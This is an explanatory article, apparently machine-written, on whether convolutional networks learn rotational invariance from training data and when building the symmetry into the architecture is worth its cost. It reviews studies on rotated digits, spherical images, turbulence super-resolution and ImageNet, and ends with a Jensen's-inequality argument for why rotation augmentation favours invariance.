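# Do convolutional networks learn rotational invariance from data, and when is built-in symmetry worth its cost?

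## What is rotational invariance, and why do convolutional networks lack it?

A model is rotationally invariant if its output stays the same when the input image is rotated. A convolutional neural network (CNN), a machine-learning model used mostly on images, finds patterns by sliding small grids of numbers across a picture. This design guarantees the same response to a pattern anywhere in the picture, but it does not guarantee the same response if the pattern is rotated.

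The lack of rotational invariance rarely matters for holiday photographs, since people hold their cameras upright. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) gives histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, as an example where it does matter. The orientation of a tissue sample is arbitrary, so a network whose output changes with it creates uncertainty.

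Engineers have two main ways to deal with this. Rotation augmentation trains an ordinary CNN on randomly rotated copies of its images, so that it learns to handle rotations from examples. An equivariant network has layers constrained to handle a chosen set of rotations correctly, whatever values training gives its weights. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, note that augmentation works with any architecture and any set of transformations, but that the symmetry it teaches is approximate and may fail on unfamiliar data.

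### Why convolution commutes with shifts

A computer represents a grey-scale image as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer places a filter, often a 3 by 3 grid of numbers, over a patch of the image, multiplies each filter number by the pixel beneath it, and adds the products to get one output number. It then moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The resulting grid of outputs, called a feature map, has high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Training sets the numbers in the filters. Later layers do the same thing to the feature maps of earlier ones.

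Write f(y) for the pixel at position y, and ψ for the filter. The output at position x is

(f ⋆ ψ)(x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − x)

Now shift the image by t, so that the pixel at y is the old f(y − t). Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, show what happens by relabelling the positions in the sum:

Σ_y f(y − t) ψ(y − x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − (x − t)) = (f ⋆ ψ)(x − t)

The right-hand side is the old feature map, moved by t. Shifting and then filtering gives the same result as filtering and then shifting, so the two operations commute. This holds because the filter value depends only on the offset y − x, and a shift does not change offsets. In real networks, the equality is only approximate at the edges of the image and when filters move more than one pixel at a time.

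### Why it does not commute with rotation

A rotation does change offsets. Take a filter that detects vertical edges, a patch with such an edge, and the same patch after a quarter-turn anticlockwise:

```
  filter         patch       turned patch
-1  0  1        0  0  1        1  1  1
-1  0  1        0  0  1        0  0  0
-1  0  1        0  0  1        0  0  0
```

On the upright patch, the filter multiplies each of the three bright pixels by 1, and the output is 3. On the rotated patch, it multiplies them by −1, 0 and 1, and the output is 0, even though the edge is just as sharp. If filtering commuted with rotation, the output would still be 3, because rotating a single number in place doesn't change it.

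Cohen and Welling derive the general rule. With L_r for "rotate by r",

(L_r f) ⋆ ψ = L_r (f ⋆ L_r⁻¹ψ)

Filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter turned the opposite way, then rotating the output. Rotating before filtering and rotating after filtering therefore give the same result for every image only if the filter looks the same after the turn.

Some filters, such as the Laplacian, do treat all four directions alike. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) tested the Laplacian and Sobel-X, a close relative of the edge filter above, on all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. The score measured how far the coarsened outputs for an image and its rotated copy determine each other, with 1 meaning completely. The Laplacian scored 1 at every quarter-turn. Sobel-X scored 0.195 at 90 and 270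 degrees, but 1 at 180 degrees, where its output only changes sign, just as the toy filter's output changes from 3 to −3. A layer made only of symmetric filters would work poorly, though, because each filter gives the same number for a vertical edge and a horizontal one.

An ordinary CNN can do better by learning rotated copies of its filters. Suppose the layer has four copies of the edge filter, each rotated a quarter-turn from the last. On the upright patch they output 3, 0, −3, 0, and on the turned patch they output 0, 3, 0, −3. The numbers are the same but shifted by one place, so the maximum is 3 both times. As Cohen and Welling point out, a CNN that learns such copies has a stack of feature maps that transforms predictably, even though no single map does. However, the architecture doesn't force the CNN to learn them.

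### Invariance, equivariance, groups and orbits

The four filters show two properties that researchers distinguish. Let f now stand for a whole network, x for an input and g for a rotation.

- **Invariance:** f(gx) = f(x). The output stays the same when the input rotates, like the maximum of the four filters.
- **Equivariance:** f(gx) = g f(x). The output changes in a fixed, known way when the input rotates, like the list of four numbers moving along by one place.

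The g on the right-hand side acts on outputs, and its action need not resemble rotating an image. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which g leaves every output unchanged.

Both definitions refer to a set of rotations, which should form a rotation group, meaning that combining any two members or reversing one gives a member of the set. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form the group C4. Rotations by 0 and 90 degrees alone don't form a group, because two 90-degree rotations make a 180-degree rotation, which isn't in the set. C8 contains the rotations in steps of 45 degrees, and SO(2) contains rotations by every angle in the plane. The orbit of an image under a group is the set of all versions of it produced by the group's rotations. A handwritten 7 has an orbit of four images under C4, and an invariant network gives all four the same output.

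Classification calls for invariance, because a tumour cell is still a tumour cell when the microscope slide is rotated. Segmentation, which labels every pixel, calls for equivariance, meaning that when the image rotates, the predicted outline of the tumour has to rotate with it. Otherwise the network would mark the wrong tissue. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about object detectors, whose boxes should follow the objects.

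In flow prediction, rotation changes the direction of each velocity as well as its position. Balla, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Augmentation from Distributional Symmetry in Turbulence Super-Resolution*, trained CNNs to fill in fine detail in coarse simulations of turbulence, where each grid cell holds a velocity that can be pictured as an arrow. When the input is rotated, a correct prediction must move every arrow and also turn it. After a quarter-turn anticlockwise, for example, an eastward arrow at the top ends up on the left, pointing north.

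Even a classifier can benefit from equivariance in its inner layers. Cohen and Welling argue that if early features were invariant, later layers could not detect whether an object's parts are arranged correctly.

### What a pixel grid allows

The rotations so far have been quarter-turns because a quarter-turn of a square image moves pixel values to new grid positions without changing them. A 45-degree turn moves the pixel one step to the right of the centre to a point 0.71 steps right and 0.71 steps up, which lies between four grid positions. Software has to estimate the new grid values by blending neighbouring pixels, a process called interpolation, which blurs the image slightly. The damage is greater at the corners. If the frame stays the same size, about 17 per cent of the image's area rotates out of view and is replaced by blank triangles.

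So a network's response to an image at 45 degrees mixes the effects of the rotation and the damage to the image. Schlesinger and colleagues measured equivariance in a network with rotation built in. Its error was zero at a quarter-turn and about 13 per cent of the size of the output at 114.6 degrees, which they attributed to interpolation. In *REViT-v2*, Zaheer, Moon and Park (2026) also attribute errors in the C8 version of their equivariant image model to interpolation. But interpolation can hardly explain all of that error, because their version for quarter-turns and mirror images, which needs no interpolation, has nearly as large an error at the same early layer.

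A network can also detect rotation from the blank corners it leaves in an image. Edixhoven and colleagues therefore black out everything beyond the largest circle that fits in the image, in both training and testing. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, instead crops to the largest upright rectangle inside the rotated picture. However, JPEG compression works in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint pattern that turns with the photograph, and some of the networks he trained to estimate angles learned to use this pattern. A network that reacts to a synthetically rotated image may be reacting to traces like these.

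Even invariance to quarter-turns can fail inside a network. Many layers shrink their input by moving the filter two pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide, starting at the left edge of a 33-pixel row, ends flush with the right edge, but in a 32-pixel row it leaves one pixel uncovered. After a quarter-turn, the uncovered strip lies along a different side of the picture content, so the filter reads different pixels. The layer handles quarter-turns exactly only when the input width minus the filter width is divisible by the step. Edixhoven and colleagues took a small network with supposedly built-in invariance to quarter-turns and trained it to tell an image from its own quarter-turn, which an invariant network cannot do. The network succeeded perfectly with a 32-pixel image and failed with a 33-pixel one.

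### Three tests that measure different things

Claims that a network "is invariant" rest on one of three measurements, and papers are not always careful about which.

Accuracy on rotated images is the share of rotated test images that a network labels correctly. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) classifies it as an indirect measure of invariance because it doesn't measure the network's internal representations.

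Agreement is the share of rotated copies that the network assigns to the same class as the original, whether or not that class is correct. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) lists this measure as prediction consistency. It doesn't account for how confident the network is.

Equivariance error compares the outputs themselves. In the form that Balla and colleagues use, for a group G with |G| rotations and N test inputs,

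E = (1 / (|G| N)) Σ_g Σ_n ‖ f(g xₙ) − g f(xₙ) ‖

The double bars stand for the size of the difference. For a classifier, g f(xₙ) is just f(xₙ). The error depends on the scale of the outputs (halving them all halves the error), and papers measure size differently, so raw figures from two papers are rarely comparable.

Suppose three networks must classify a picture of a 4 as either a 4 or a 7. Each outputs a score between 0 and 1 for "4", and a score above 0.5 counts as a 4. The group is C4.

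| Network | Scores at 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Correct labels | Turned copies that agree with the upright one | Equivariance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.60, 0.80, 0.55 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.225 |
| B | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| C | 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.018 |

Network A gets every label right, although its scores vary widely as the input rotates. Network B is perfectly invariant but always wrong. Network C has a tiny equivariance error, yet its label changes from one rotation to the next because its scores stay close to the threshold.

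Accuracy and invariance can also diverge in real networks. Kvinge and colleagues trained ordinary CNNs and C8-equivariant ones on rotated digits. All of them exceeded 98 per cent accuracy, but the equivariant networks' predictions varied less across each orbit. The equivariant networks' internal features were more invariant than the ordinary networks' by one common measure of distance and less invariant by another. Untrained CNNs with random weights gave steadier predictions than either kind of trained network, probably because an untrained network barely responds to its input. These untrained networks are roughly like network B, and they are a good reason to check accuracy before treating a low equivariance error as a sign of quality.

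### Rotated MNIST

Those digits come from the field's standard test, a rotated version of MNIST. MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale images of handwritten digits. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures*, Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) took digits from MNIST, rotated each by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees, and kept its label. Their set has 10,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation (choosing settings) and 50,000 for testing.

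Rotation made the problem much harder for the methods of the time. The best of them, a support vector machine (a classifier that predates deep learning), mislabelled 3.03 per cent of upright digits and 10.38 per cent of rotated ones, with the same number of training images for each. The small training set makes the benchmark useful for testing how many examples a method needs. The benchmark is easier in one respect, because roughly 1,000 images per digit are spread evenly around the circle. A network therefore sees every digit about three times per degree, and the test images contain no orientation missing from training. A 6 turned upside down has nearly the same shape as a 9, which is a known problem, and Kvinge and colleagues used only the digits 0 to 8.

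Researchers still report results on it. The small equivariant models that Zaheer and colleagues tested in 2026 all scored between 98.2 and 98.3 per cent, which makes it hard to tell good methods apart by accuracy alone.

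## Do ordinary convolutional networks learn to handle rotated images?

Ordinary CNNs learn to handle rotated images if they train on them, though rarely perfectly. A CNN trained only on upright images loses much of its accuracy when the images are rotated. Rotation augmentation recovers most of that accuracy, though the exact amount depends on the data, the size of the network and the task. Some datasets already contain patterns in many orientations. A turbulent fluid, for example, has eddies pointing in many directions, and a CNN trained on it becomes partly equivariant without augmentation.

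### Training on rotated digits and photographs

In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues (2023) trained two small CNN designs on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. They trained each design on each dataset twice, once with upright images and once with images rotated by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. They then tested every network on both upright and rotated images.

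On MNIST, networks trained on rotated digits lost only 1 to 2 percentage points on upright ones. Networks trained on upright digits lost about 55 points on rotated ones, but still scored about 40 per cent, four times what guessing would give. Quiroga and colleagues attribute this partly to the digits themselves, since a 0 looks much the same at any angle and a 1 or an 8 looks the same after a half-turn. Random angles also leave some digits nearly upright. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar, with a larger drop for the networks trained on upright images.

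The study then tested two designs meant to handle rotation better. A spatial transformer adds a small network that estimates how far the image has turned and rotates it back before classification. A group CNN, the equivariant design that Cohen and Welling introduced, applies each filter in several orientations, here the four quarter-turns and their mirror images. With rotated training images, neither design clearly beat the ordinary CNN. With upright training images, one of the two group CNNs beat the ordinary networks on rotated tests by 0.1 (presumably ten percentage points). The gain is small for a network with built-in symmetry, but its rotational symmetry covers only quarter-turns and the test used every angle.

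The experiment has several weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, Quiroga and colleagues stopped training one of the designs at about 80 per cent accuracy to save computing time, although the same design had reached 91 per cent in earlier work. They used accuracy on the test images to decide when training had finished, which tends to inflate the scores. The comparison between designs was also uneven. A group CNN produces four times as many feature maps, and they halved its parameters "as a compromise", yet they state in their conclusion that all the designs had the same number of parameters.

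*GC-LIF* (Luu, Luu and Thang, 2026) avoids most of these problems. It mainly studies spiking networks, whose units exchange pulses instead of continuous values, but it also compares an ordinary CNN with a group CNN on five image sets. Luu, Luu and Thang held out a tenth of the training images to choose which version of each network to keep, and repeated every run four times. They also matched the parameter counts (16,890 against 16,514 on the small grey-scale images). Their main test used exact quarter-turns, which require no interpolation.

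Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes. The last three columns give accuracy averaged over all four orientations of every test image.

| Images | CNN, upright training, upright test | CNN, upright training, all orientations | CNN, rotated training, all orientations | Group CNN, upright training, all orientations |
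|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 43.2% | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.1% | 34.5% | 87.7% | 91.4% |
| KMNIST | 93.9% | 35.3% | 79.6% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.9% | 46.7% | 73.0% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.5% | 30.3% | 42.4% | 47.2% |

The 43.2 per cent accuracy on MNIST is inflated because a quarter of the test images are upright. On the rotated digits alone, the CNN trained on upright images scored about 24 per cent. Augmentation recovered 95 per cent of the lost accuracy on MNIST, so "nearly as good as upright" is a fair description for digits. It overstates the result for harder images, since augmentation recovered 76 per cent of the loss on KMNIST and 63 per cent on CIFAR-100.

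The group CNN, which never trained on a rotated image, had the higher average on all five datasets. On three (Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and CIFAR-10), the gap was larger than variation between runs could easily explain. But the group CNN also did about four times as much arithmetic per image. Luu and colleagues didn't test an ordinary CNN with the same amount of computation, so we can't tell from their table which approach is better when both use the same amount.

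Luu and colleagues also tested rotations in steps of 45 degrees, and here the group CNN needed augmentation too. A version built for C8 and trained on upright characters scored only 56 per cent on KMNIST, because neither images nor filters can be rotated exactly by 45 degrees on a pixel grid. Training on rotated characters raised its score to 92 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for an ordinary CNN trained the same way. With augmentation, the group CNN clearly outperformed the ordinary CNN on all five datasets. In contrast, Quiroga and colleagues found that the group design brought no gain. Luu and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, but their networks are much smaller, and a small network probably has more to gain from sharing filters between orientations.

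### Retraining one layer at a time

Quiroga and colleagues also asked how much of a network has to change before it can handle rotation. They trained a network on upright images, copied it, and retrained only one layer of the copy on rotated images. They repeated this for each layer and for groups of layers.

Retraining any layer helped to some extent. Retraining the layers near the output helped most, except for the final one. This shows that early layers trained only on upright digits still pass on enough information about a rotated digit for a later layer to recognise it. A network trained on upright images fails on rotated ones largely because its later layers were never trained to use that information.

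The failure of the final layer fits this account. In the design that ends in fully connected layers (where every output depends on every input), Quiroga and colleagues suggest that the second-to-last layer has already discarded information about rotated digits. In their other design, the last layer can only reweight the existing feature maps at each position, so it can't combine neighbouring positions into a new pattern. The experiment suggests that retraining the second-to-last layer may be a good first step for someone who already has a network trained on upright images, since it takes little computation, at least for small networks like these.

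### Digits on a sphere

Rotating a flat picture takes one angle. Gerken, Carlsson and colleagues set a harder test in *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images* (2022) by projecting MNIST digits onto a sphere and rotating it at random in three dimensions. The ordinary CNN received the sphere unrolled into a flat grid of latitude and longitude, like a world map, which badly stretched digits near the poles. The equivariant network computed its convolutions on the sphere itself.

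Gerken and colleagues trained the equivariant network on unrotated digits and the ordinary CNNs on randomly rotated copies. To avoid favouring either type of network, they generated 20 random architectures for each size range and kept the best one.

In classification, a large enough ordinary CNN nearly matched an equivariant network when trained on enough rotated images. The equivariant network had 150,000 parameters and reached 97.64 per cent accuracy, and training it on more than the original 60,000 images did not improve it. Ordinary CNNs with 114,000, 500,000 and 2.5 million parameters were less accurate on the smaller training sets but kept improving as rotated copies were added. A CNN with 5 million parameters, 33 times as many as the equivariant network, reached 97.49 per cent after training on a very large augmented set.

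In segmentation, ordinary CNNs didn't catch up with the equivariant network. The networks had to mark which pixels belonged to the digit and identify the digit. The score was the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by their combined area, with the background left out. An equivariant network with 204,000 parameters scored 78.28 per cent after training on 60,000 unrotated images. Ordinary CNNs with up to 5.5 million parameters levelled off well below that. The largest did no better than one with 1 million parameters, and increasing the training set from 240,000 to 1.2 million rotated images made little difference.

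The ordinary CNNs could represent the task itself. When Gerken and colleagues trained and tested them on unrotated digits, the larger ones slightly outperformed the equivariant network. On rotated digits, the same CNNs' accuracy fell almost to chance. The equivariant network also stayed ahead when the sphere showed four digits, or clothing instead of digits.

These results overstate the benefit of rotational symmetry because the equivariant network had a second advantage. It worked on an undistorted sphere, while the ordinary CNN worked on a grid that stretched shapes towards the poles. Gerken and colleagues' control shows that this distortion matters, because the ordinary CNNs did considerably worse when unrotated digits were at the pole instead of the centre of the grid. They deliberately chose a CNN that was not adapted to spheres, to find the limits of augmentation, and suggest comparing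 against adapted CNNs next.

The equivariant network was also slower. It took 111 milliseconds to segment one image, while an ordinary CNN with about as many parameters took 5.93 milliseconds.

### When the data already contain rotation

In all these experiments, researchers rotated the images on purpose. A dataset can also naturally contain the same kind of structure in many orientations. Yasuda and Onishi (2022), in *Rotationally Equivariant Super-Resolution of Velocity Fields in Two-Dimensional Fluids*, work out when this natural variation is enough to teach a network equivariance. Their networks perform super-resolution, predicting a detailed flow from a coarse version of it.

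Suppose that the dataset D consists of pairs (v_L, v_H), where v_L is a coarse flow and v_H is the detailed flow it came from. Yasuda and Onishi call the dataset rotationally consistent if every pair also appears in rotated form:

(v_L, v_H) ∈ D implies (R v_L, R v_H) ∈ D, for every rotation R in the group.

An accurate model f trained on such data satisfies both f(v_L) ≈ v_H and f(R v_L) ≈ R v_H. Together, these give f(R v_L) ≈ R f(v_L), which is the definition of equivariance. Conversely, a model can be both accurate and equivariant only if the pairs in the data rotate together.

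The condition concerns pairs, so symmetrical physics doesn't guarantee it. Suppose that a researcher makes the coarse flow by keeping the top-left value of each 2-by-2 block:

```
 block      after a quarter-turn anticlockwise
 a  b                   b  d
 c  d                   a  c
```

The coarse value is a for the original block and b for the rotated one. Rotating the detailed flow therefore changes which values the coarse version keeps, so the data no longer contain the rotated pair. Keeping the central value of each 3-by-3 block avoids the problem, because the centre stays in place. Yasuda and Onishi found that forcing equivariance on a network made it less accurate when the data broke the condition in this way. They also found that ordinary CNNs learned rotational equivariance without augmentation when the data met the condition.

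No real dataset contains an exact rotated copy of every example, so the condition can only hold approximately. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (McConkey, Balla and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of meeting it approximately in three dimensions. The data came from a detailed simulation of fluid flowing between two parallel walls. The networks received a coarse version and had to restore four times the resolution in each direction, so each coarse cell became 64 fine ones.

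McConkey and colleagues trained separate networks on cubes of fluid from two regions of the channel. Near a wall, the motion is strongly anisotropic, meaning that it differs by direction. In the middle, eddies are oriented more evenly, so the motion is closer to isotropic, though it still has some preferred direction. The researchers measured equivariance over the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself (any of six faces can point up, with four quarter-turns for each). Like quarter-turns of a square image, these rotations need no interpolation.

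The ordinary CNN's equivariance error fell as the number of training samples grew, and it fell faster for data from the middle of the channel than for data from near the wall. Adding rotations to the training data reduced the error further in both regions, especially near the wall, where the flow itself contained fewer orientations.

The variety of samples can matter more than their number, though, because successive moments of a flow look much alike. In an earlier version of Balla and colleagues' experiment, training on three separate cubes from a single moment in the middle of the channel gave about the same equivariance error as training on 100 successive snapshots of one cube.

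The error also depended on the size of the eddies. It was lower for small eddies, as expected if they are nearly isotropic even when large ones are not, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov hypothesized. McConkey and colleagues caution that small eddies also carry less energy, so a smaller absolute error at that scale isn't conclusive. At scales too fine to appear in the coarse input, the error rose again to a sharp peak, which they link to the way the network enlarges its input.

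### How much equivariance helped in turbulence

The same study compared three networks, each trained on 1,500 samples from one cube. The ordinary and augmented CNNs each had 1.79 million parameters, and an equivariant network with the 24 rotations built in had 246,000. McConkey and colleagues tested them on later moments of the same flow, on a flow with a Reynolds number about five times higher (and so a wider range of eddy sizes), and on the region of the channel the networks had not trained on.

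Each cell below gives the prediction error followed by the equivariance error, both in thousandths. The simulation sets the average flow speed to 1, so a prediction error of 1.9 is about 0.2 per cent of that speed.

| Training region | Network | Same flow | Higher Reynolds number | Other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | CNN | 1.9 / 3.4 | 6.7 / 4.7 | 6.1 / 8.0 |
| Middle | CNN with augmentation | 1.7 / 2.0 | 6.6 / 3.0 | 5.6 / 4.6 |
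| Middle | Equivariant network | 1.6 / 0.015 | 6.5 / 0.016 | 5.5 / 0.033 |
| Near wall | CNN | 5.7 / 17 | 13 / 17 | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Near wall | CNN with augmentation | 5.7 / 5.5 | 13 / 6.3 | 1.9 / 2.8 |
| Near wall | Equivariant network | 5.5 / 0.051 | 13 / 0.051 | 1.8 / 0.038 |

The table is good evidence that CNNs learn equivariance from isotropic data, because its last column compares CNNs on the same test data. Near-wall flow is harder to predict, so a higher equivariance error there could reflect larger errors of every kind. On flow from the middle of the channel, the CNN trained in the middle had an equivariance error of 3.4, and the CNN trained near the wall had 8.5. On near-wall flow, the errors were 8.0 and 17, respectively. In both places, training on the more isotropic data cut the error by more than half.

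The evidence that equivariance makes predictions more accurate is weaker. McConkey and colleagues report that networks with lower equivariance error predicted new flows more accurately. They point out that the equivariant network followed the same trend without augmentation, so augmentation alone can't explain the trend. Yet near the wall, augmentation cut the equivariance error by two thirds and left the prediction error on the same flow unchanged at 5.7. On near-wall flow, the CNN trained on flow from the middle was more equivariant than the CNN trained on near-wall flow, but it had a higher prediction error (6.1 against 5.7).

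Their figures don't support their claim that the equivariant network's lead over the augmented CNN grows on unfamiliar flows. The lead was 0.1 or 0.2 on the same flow, 0.1 in the other region, and at most 0.1 at the higher Reynolds number. The table doesn't include the variation between repeated runs, so leads this small could be partly chance.

The equivariant network clearly achieved equal or slightly better accuracy with about a seventh of the parameters and a similar training time. McConkey and colleagues recommend building the symmetry in for turbulence, where detailed simulations take a lot of computation and training data is scarce. If that takes too much engineering effort, they suggest augmentation and a training set that includes anisotropic flows.

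### Photographs mostly lack rotation

Everyday photographs are a much poorer source of rotations than turbulence. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of animals and objects. They scored invariance as

(b − d) / b

where d is the distance between the network's internal features for an image and for a transformed copy, and b is the corresponding distance for two unrelated images. A score of 1 means that the transformation changed nothing. A score of 0 means that it changed the features as much as switching to another picture.

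Training made the networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in colour and brightness, but less invariant to rotation. Kvinge and colleagues' untrained CNNs may have been steady because they barely responded to their input. That is a weaker explanation for the untrained networks' greater rotation invariance here, because a network that gave nearly the same features for every image would have a small b as well as a small d.

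Bouchacourt and colleagues tested whether the photographs could explain this pattern. They took pairs of images from the same class, transformed one, and checked whether its features moved closer to those of the other. If they did, the transformation describes a way in which members of that class differ. Changes of appearance, such as colour, were the best match for 78 per cent of classes. Rotation was the best match for velvet, wool and similar fabrics, which have no natural upright orientation. Across ImageNet, training tended to increase invariance to the transformations that matched differences within a class.

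This is a correlation in a single dataset, and it measures image similarity using a network's own features. But it offers a simple reason why ImageNet networks handle rotation poorly. People photograph dogs and buses the right way up, so a network can classify them well without handling other orientations.

Architecture mattered less than the data. Bouchacourt and colleagues found broadly similar invariances in a CNN and in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and lacks convolution's built-in handling of shifts. Shifts are the one symmetry built into the CNN, yet adding random shifts to its training images still raised its accuracy from 63.5 to 69.1 per cent.

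Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated test images by up to 30 degrees, shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width, and searched 775 combinations of rotation and shift for one that the network mislabelled. Under this search, accuracy fell from 99 to 26 per cent on MNIST, from 93 to 3 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 76 to 31 per cent on ImageNet.

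The next table shows their results for rotation alone. "Worst rotation" counts an image as correct only if the network labels it correctly at all 31 angles they tried.

| Images | Training | Upright | Random rotation | Worst rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 93% | 75% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90% | 91% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76% | 68% | 45% |
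| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 66% | 69% | 47% |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76% | 74% | 61% |

The gap between the last two columns is important because average accuracy hides it. A standard ImageNet network labelled 68 per cent of randomly rotated photographs correctly, but it would have mislabelled many of those photographs at some other small rotation. When Engstrom and colleagues added black borders so that nothing rotated out of the frame, the standard networks' worst-case accuracy was even lower, so missing corners don't explain the failures.

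Random augmentation worked well on MNIST, where it raised worst-case accuracy from 71 to 98 per cent. On ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy by only two points and lowered accuracy on upright photographs by ten. "Worst of ten" training tries ten random rotations and shifts of each training image and trains on the one that the network handles worst. With the same architecture, this raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet by 16 points without reducing accuracy on upright photographs, although training took about six times as long. An ordinary CNN can therefore learn to handle rotations and shifts better than the ImageNet result from random augmentation suggests.

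More recent image models still register orientation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, tested four widely used image encoders, most of them transformers. A simple linear classifier received an encoder's features for a handwritten character and for its rotated copy, and had to identify the angle. It succeeded 78 to 93 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. If the features were invariant, the classifier would have done no better than chance. A model can still ignore this information when it assigns a label, so the result doesn't show that the encoders misclassify rotated objects.

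### Coverage, capacity, training time and task

ImageNet networks lack invariance to rotation mainly because most classes in their training data appear in only a narrow range of orientations. But training on the full range doesn't guarantee invariance. Luu and colleagues trained their CNN on Japanese characters in all four orientations, and it still scored 14 points lower than it did on upright characters.

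Limited capacity is a likely reason. A group CNN reuses one filter in four orientations, while an ordinary CNN has to learn a separate filter for each, so a small network may have too few filters. Luu and colleagues' CNN for CIFAR-10 has about 67,000 parameters, judging by its layer widths. The convolutional layers of Quiroga and colleagues' simpler network for the same images have about 555,000, and they report that their networks trained with augmentation classified rotated images nearly as well as upright ones. The two studies used different angles and training schedules, so the comparison is only suggestive. Gerken and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since their ordinary CNN matched the equivariant one in classification only when it had 5 million parameters.

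Training time matters for a similar reason. Luu and colleagues gave every network 100 passes through the data, so a CNN trained on upright images processed each image 100 times in one orientation, while an augmented one processed it about 25 times in each of four. Longer training might have narrowed the gap. An equivariant network can also finish training sooner even though each step takes longer. In Gerken and colleagues' experiment, a single training step was about ten times slower for the equivariant network, but it reached about 97.5 per cent accuracy in 15 hours. The ordinary CNN took 26 hours because it needed many more rotated examples.

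The effect of the task is less clear. Gerken and colleagues conclude that augmentation can make up for the lack of built-in symmetry when the output should be invariant, as in classification, but not when it should rotate with the input, as in segmentation. The turbulence results don't fit that rule, because the output of super-resolution also rotates with the input, yet the augmented CNN's prediction error was never more than about 6 per cent above the equivariant network's.

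Yasuda and Onishi suggest distinguishing instead between local and global tasks. In super-resolution, each predicted value depends mainly on the fluid nearby. One snapshot contains many small patches in different orientations, so a CNN can learn the symmetry patch by patch even if the whole flow never appears rotated. Classification depends on the entire image, and they cite earlier work in which a CNN classifier became equivariant only with augmentation.

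Their explanation would also account for the failure on the sphere, because labelling a pixel as part of a 4 or a 7 requires recognising the whole digit. But the stretching near the poles could also have caused the failure. Running the same segmentation task on flat images, where rotation doesn't distort the digits, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

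## Why does training on rotated images produce invariance, and how exact is it?

Rotation augmentation penalises a network for giving different outputs to rotated copies of the same training image. This pushes the network towards invariance but doesn't guarantee it. Mathematicians have proved exact invariance only for the average prediction of many networks. A single network usually ends up approximately invariant, and most of the change seems to happen in its last layers.

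### Averaging over the orbit cannot raise the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights (the numbers in its filters and other layers) to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Write ℓ(p, y) for the loss of prediction p when the correct label is y. Suppose that rotation leaves the labels unchanged and that the training set contains each of N images in all |G| orientations. The augmented loss of a predictor f is

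R(f) = (1 / (N|G|)) Σ_n Σ_g ℓ(f(g xₙ), yₙ)

Now replace f with its average over the orbit:

f̄(x) = (1 / |G|) Σ_h f(hx)

The averaged predictor f̄ is exactly invariant because rotating x only reorders the |G| outputs that f̄ averages. Its loss on image xₙ is therefore ℓ(f̄(xₙ), yₙ) in every orientation.

Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, are both convex functions of the prediction. For any convex loss, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the separate losses:

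ℓ(f̄(xₙ), yₙ) ≤ (1 / |G|) Σ_h ℓ(f(h xₙ), yₙ)

Averaging both sides over the images gives R(f̄) ≤ R(f). The same argument works for equivariant tasks such as segmentation if we rotate each output back before averaging and the loss doesn't change when prediction and label rotate together.

For squared error, the difference between the two sides is exactly the variance of the outputs across the orbit. Network A in the first section gave a picture of a 4 the scores 0.95, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Its mean squared error is 0.10125. The average score, 0.725, has a squared error of 0.075625. The difference, 0.025625, is the variance of the four scores. Training on augmented data with this loss therefore reduces both the error of the averaged prediction and the variation between orientations. Training on upright images alone does not penalize the variation.

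The inequality doesn't apply to accuracy, which isn't convex. If the four scores were 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01, three of the four labels would be correct. The average is 0.385, so the averaged predictor would get all four wrong, even though its loss is lower.

### What the inequality leaves open

By Jensen's inequality, every predictor has an invariant counterpart that is at least as good on the augmented data, but this doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

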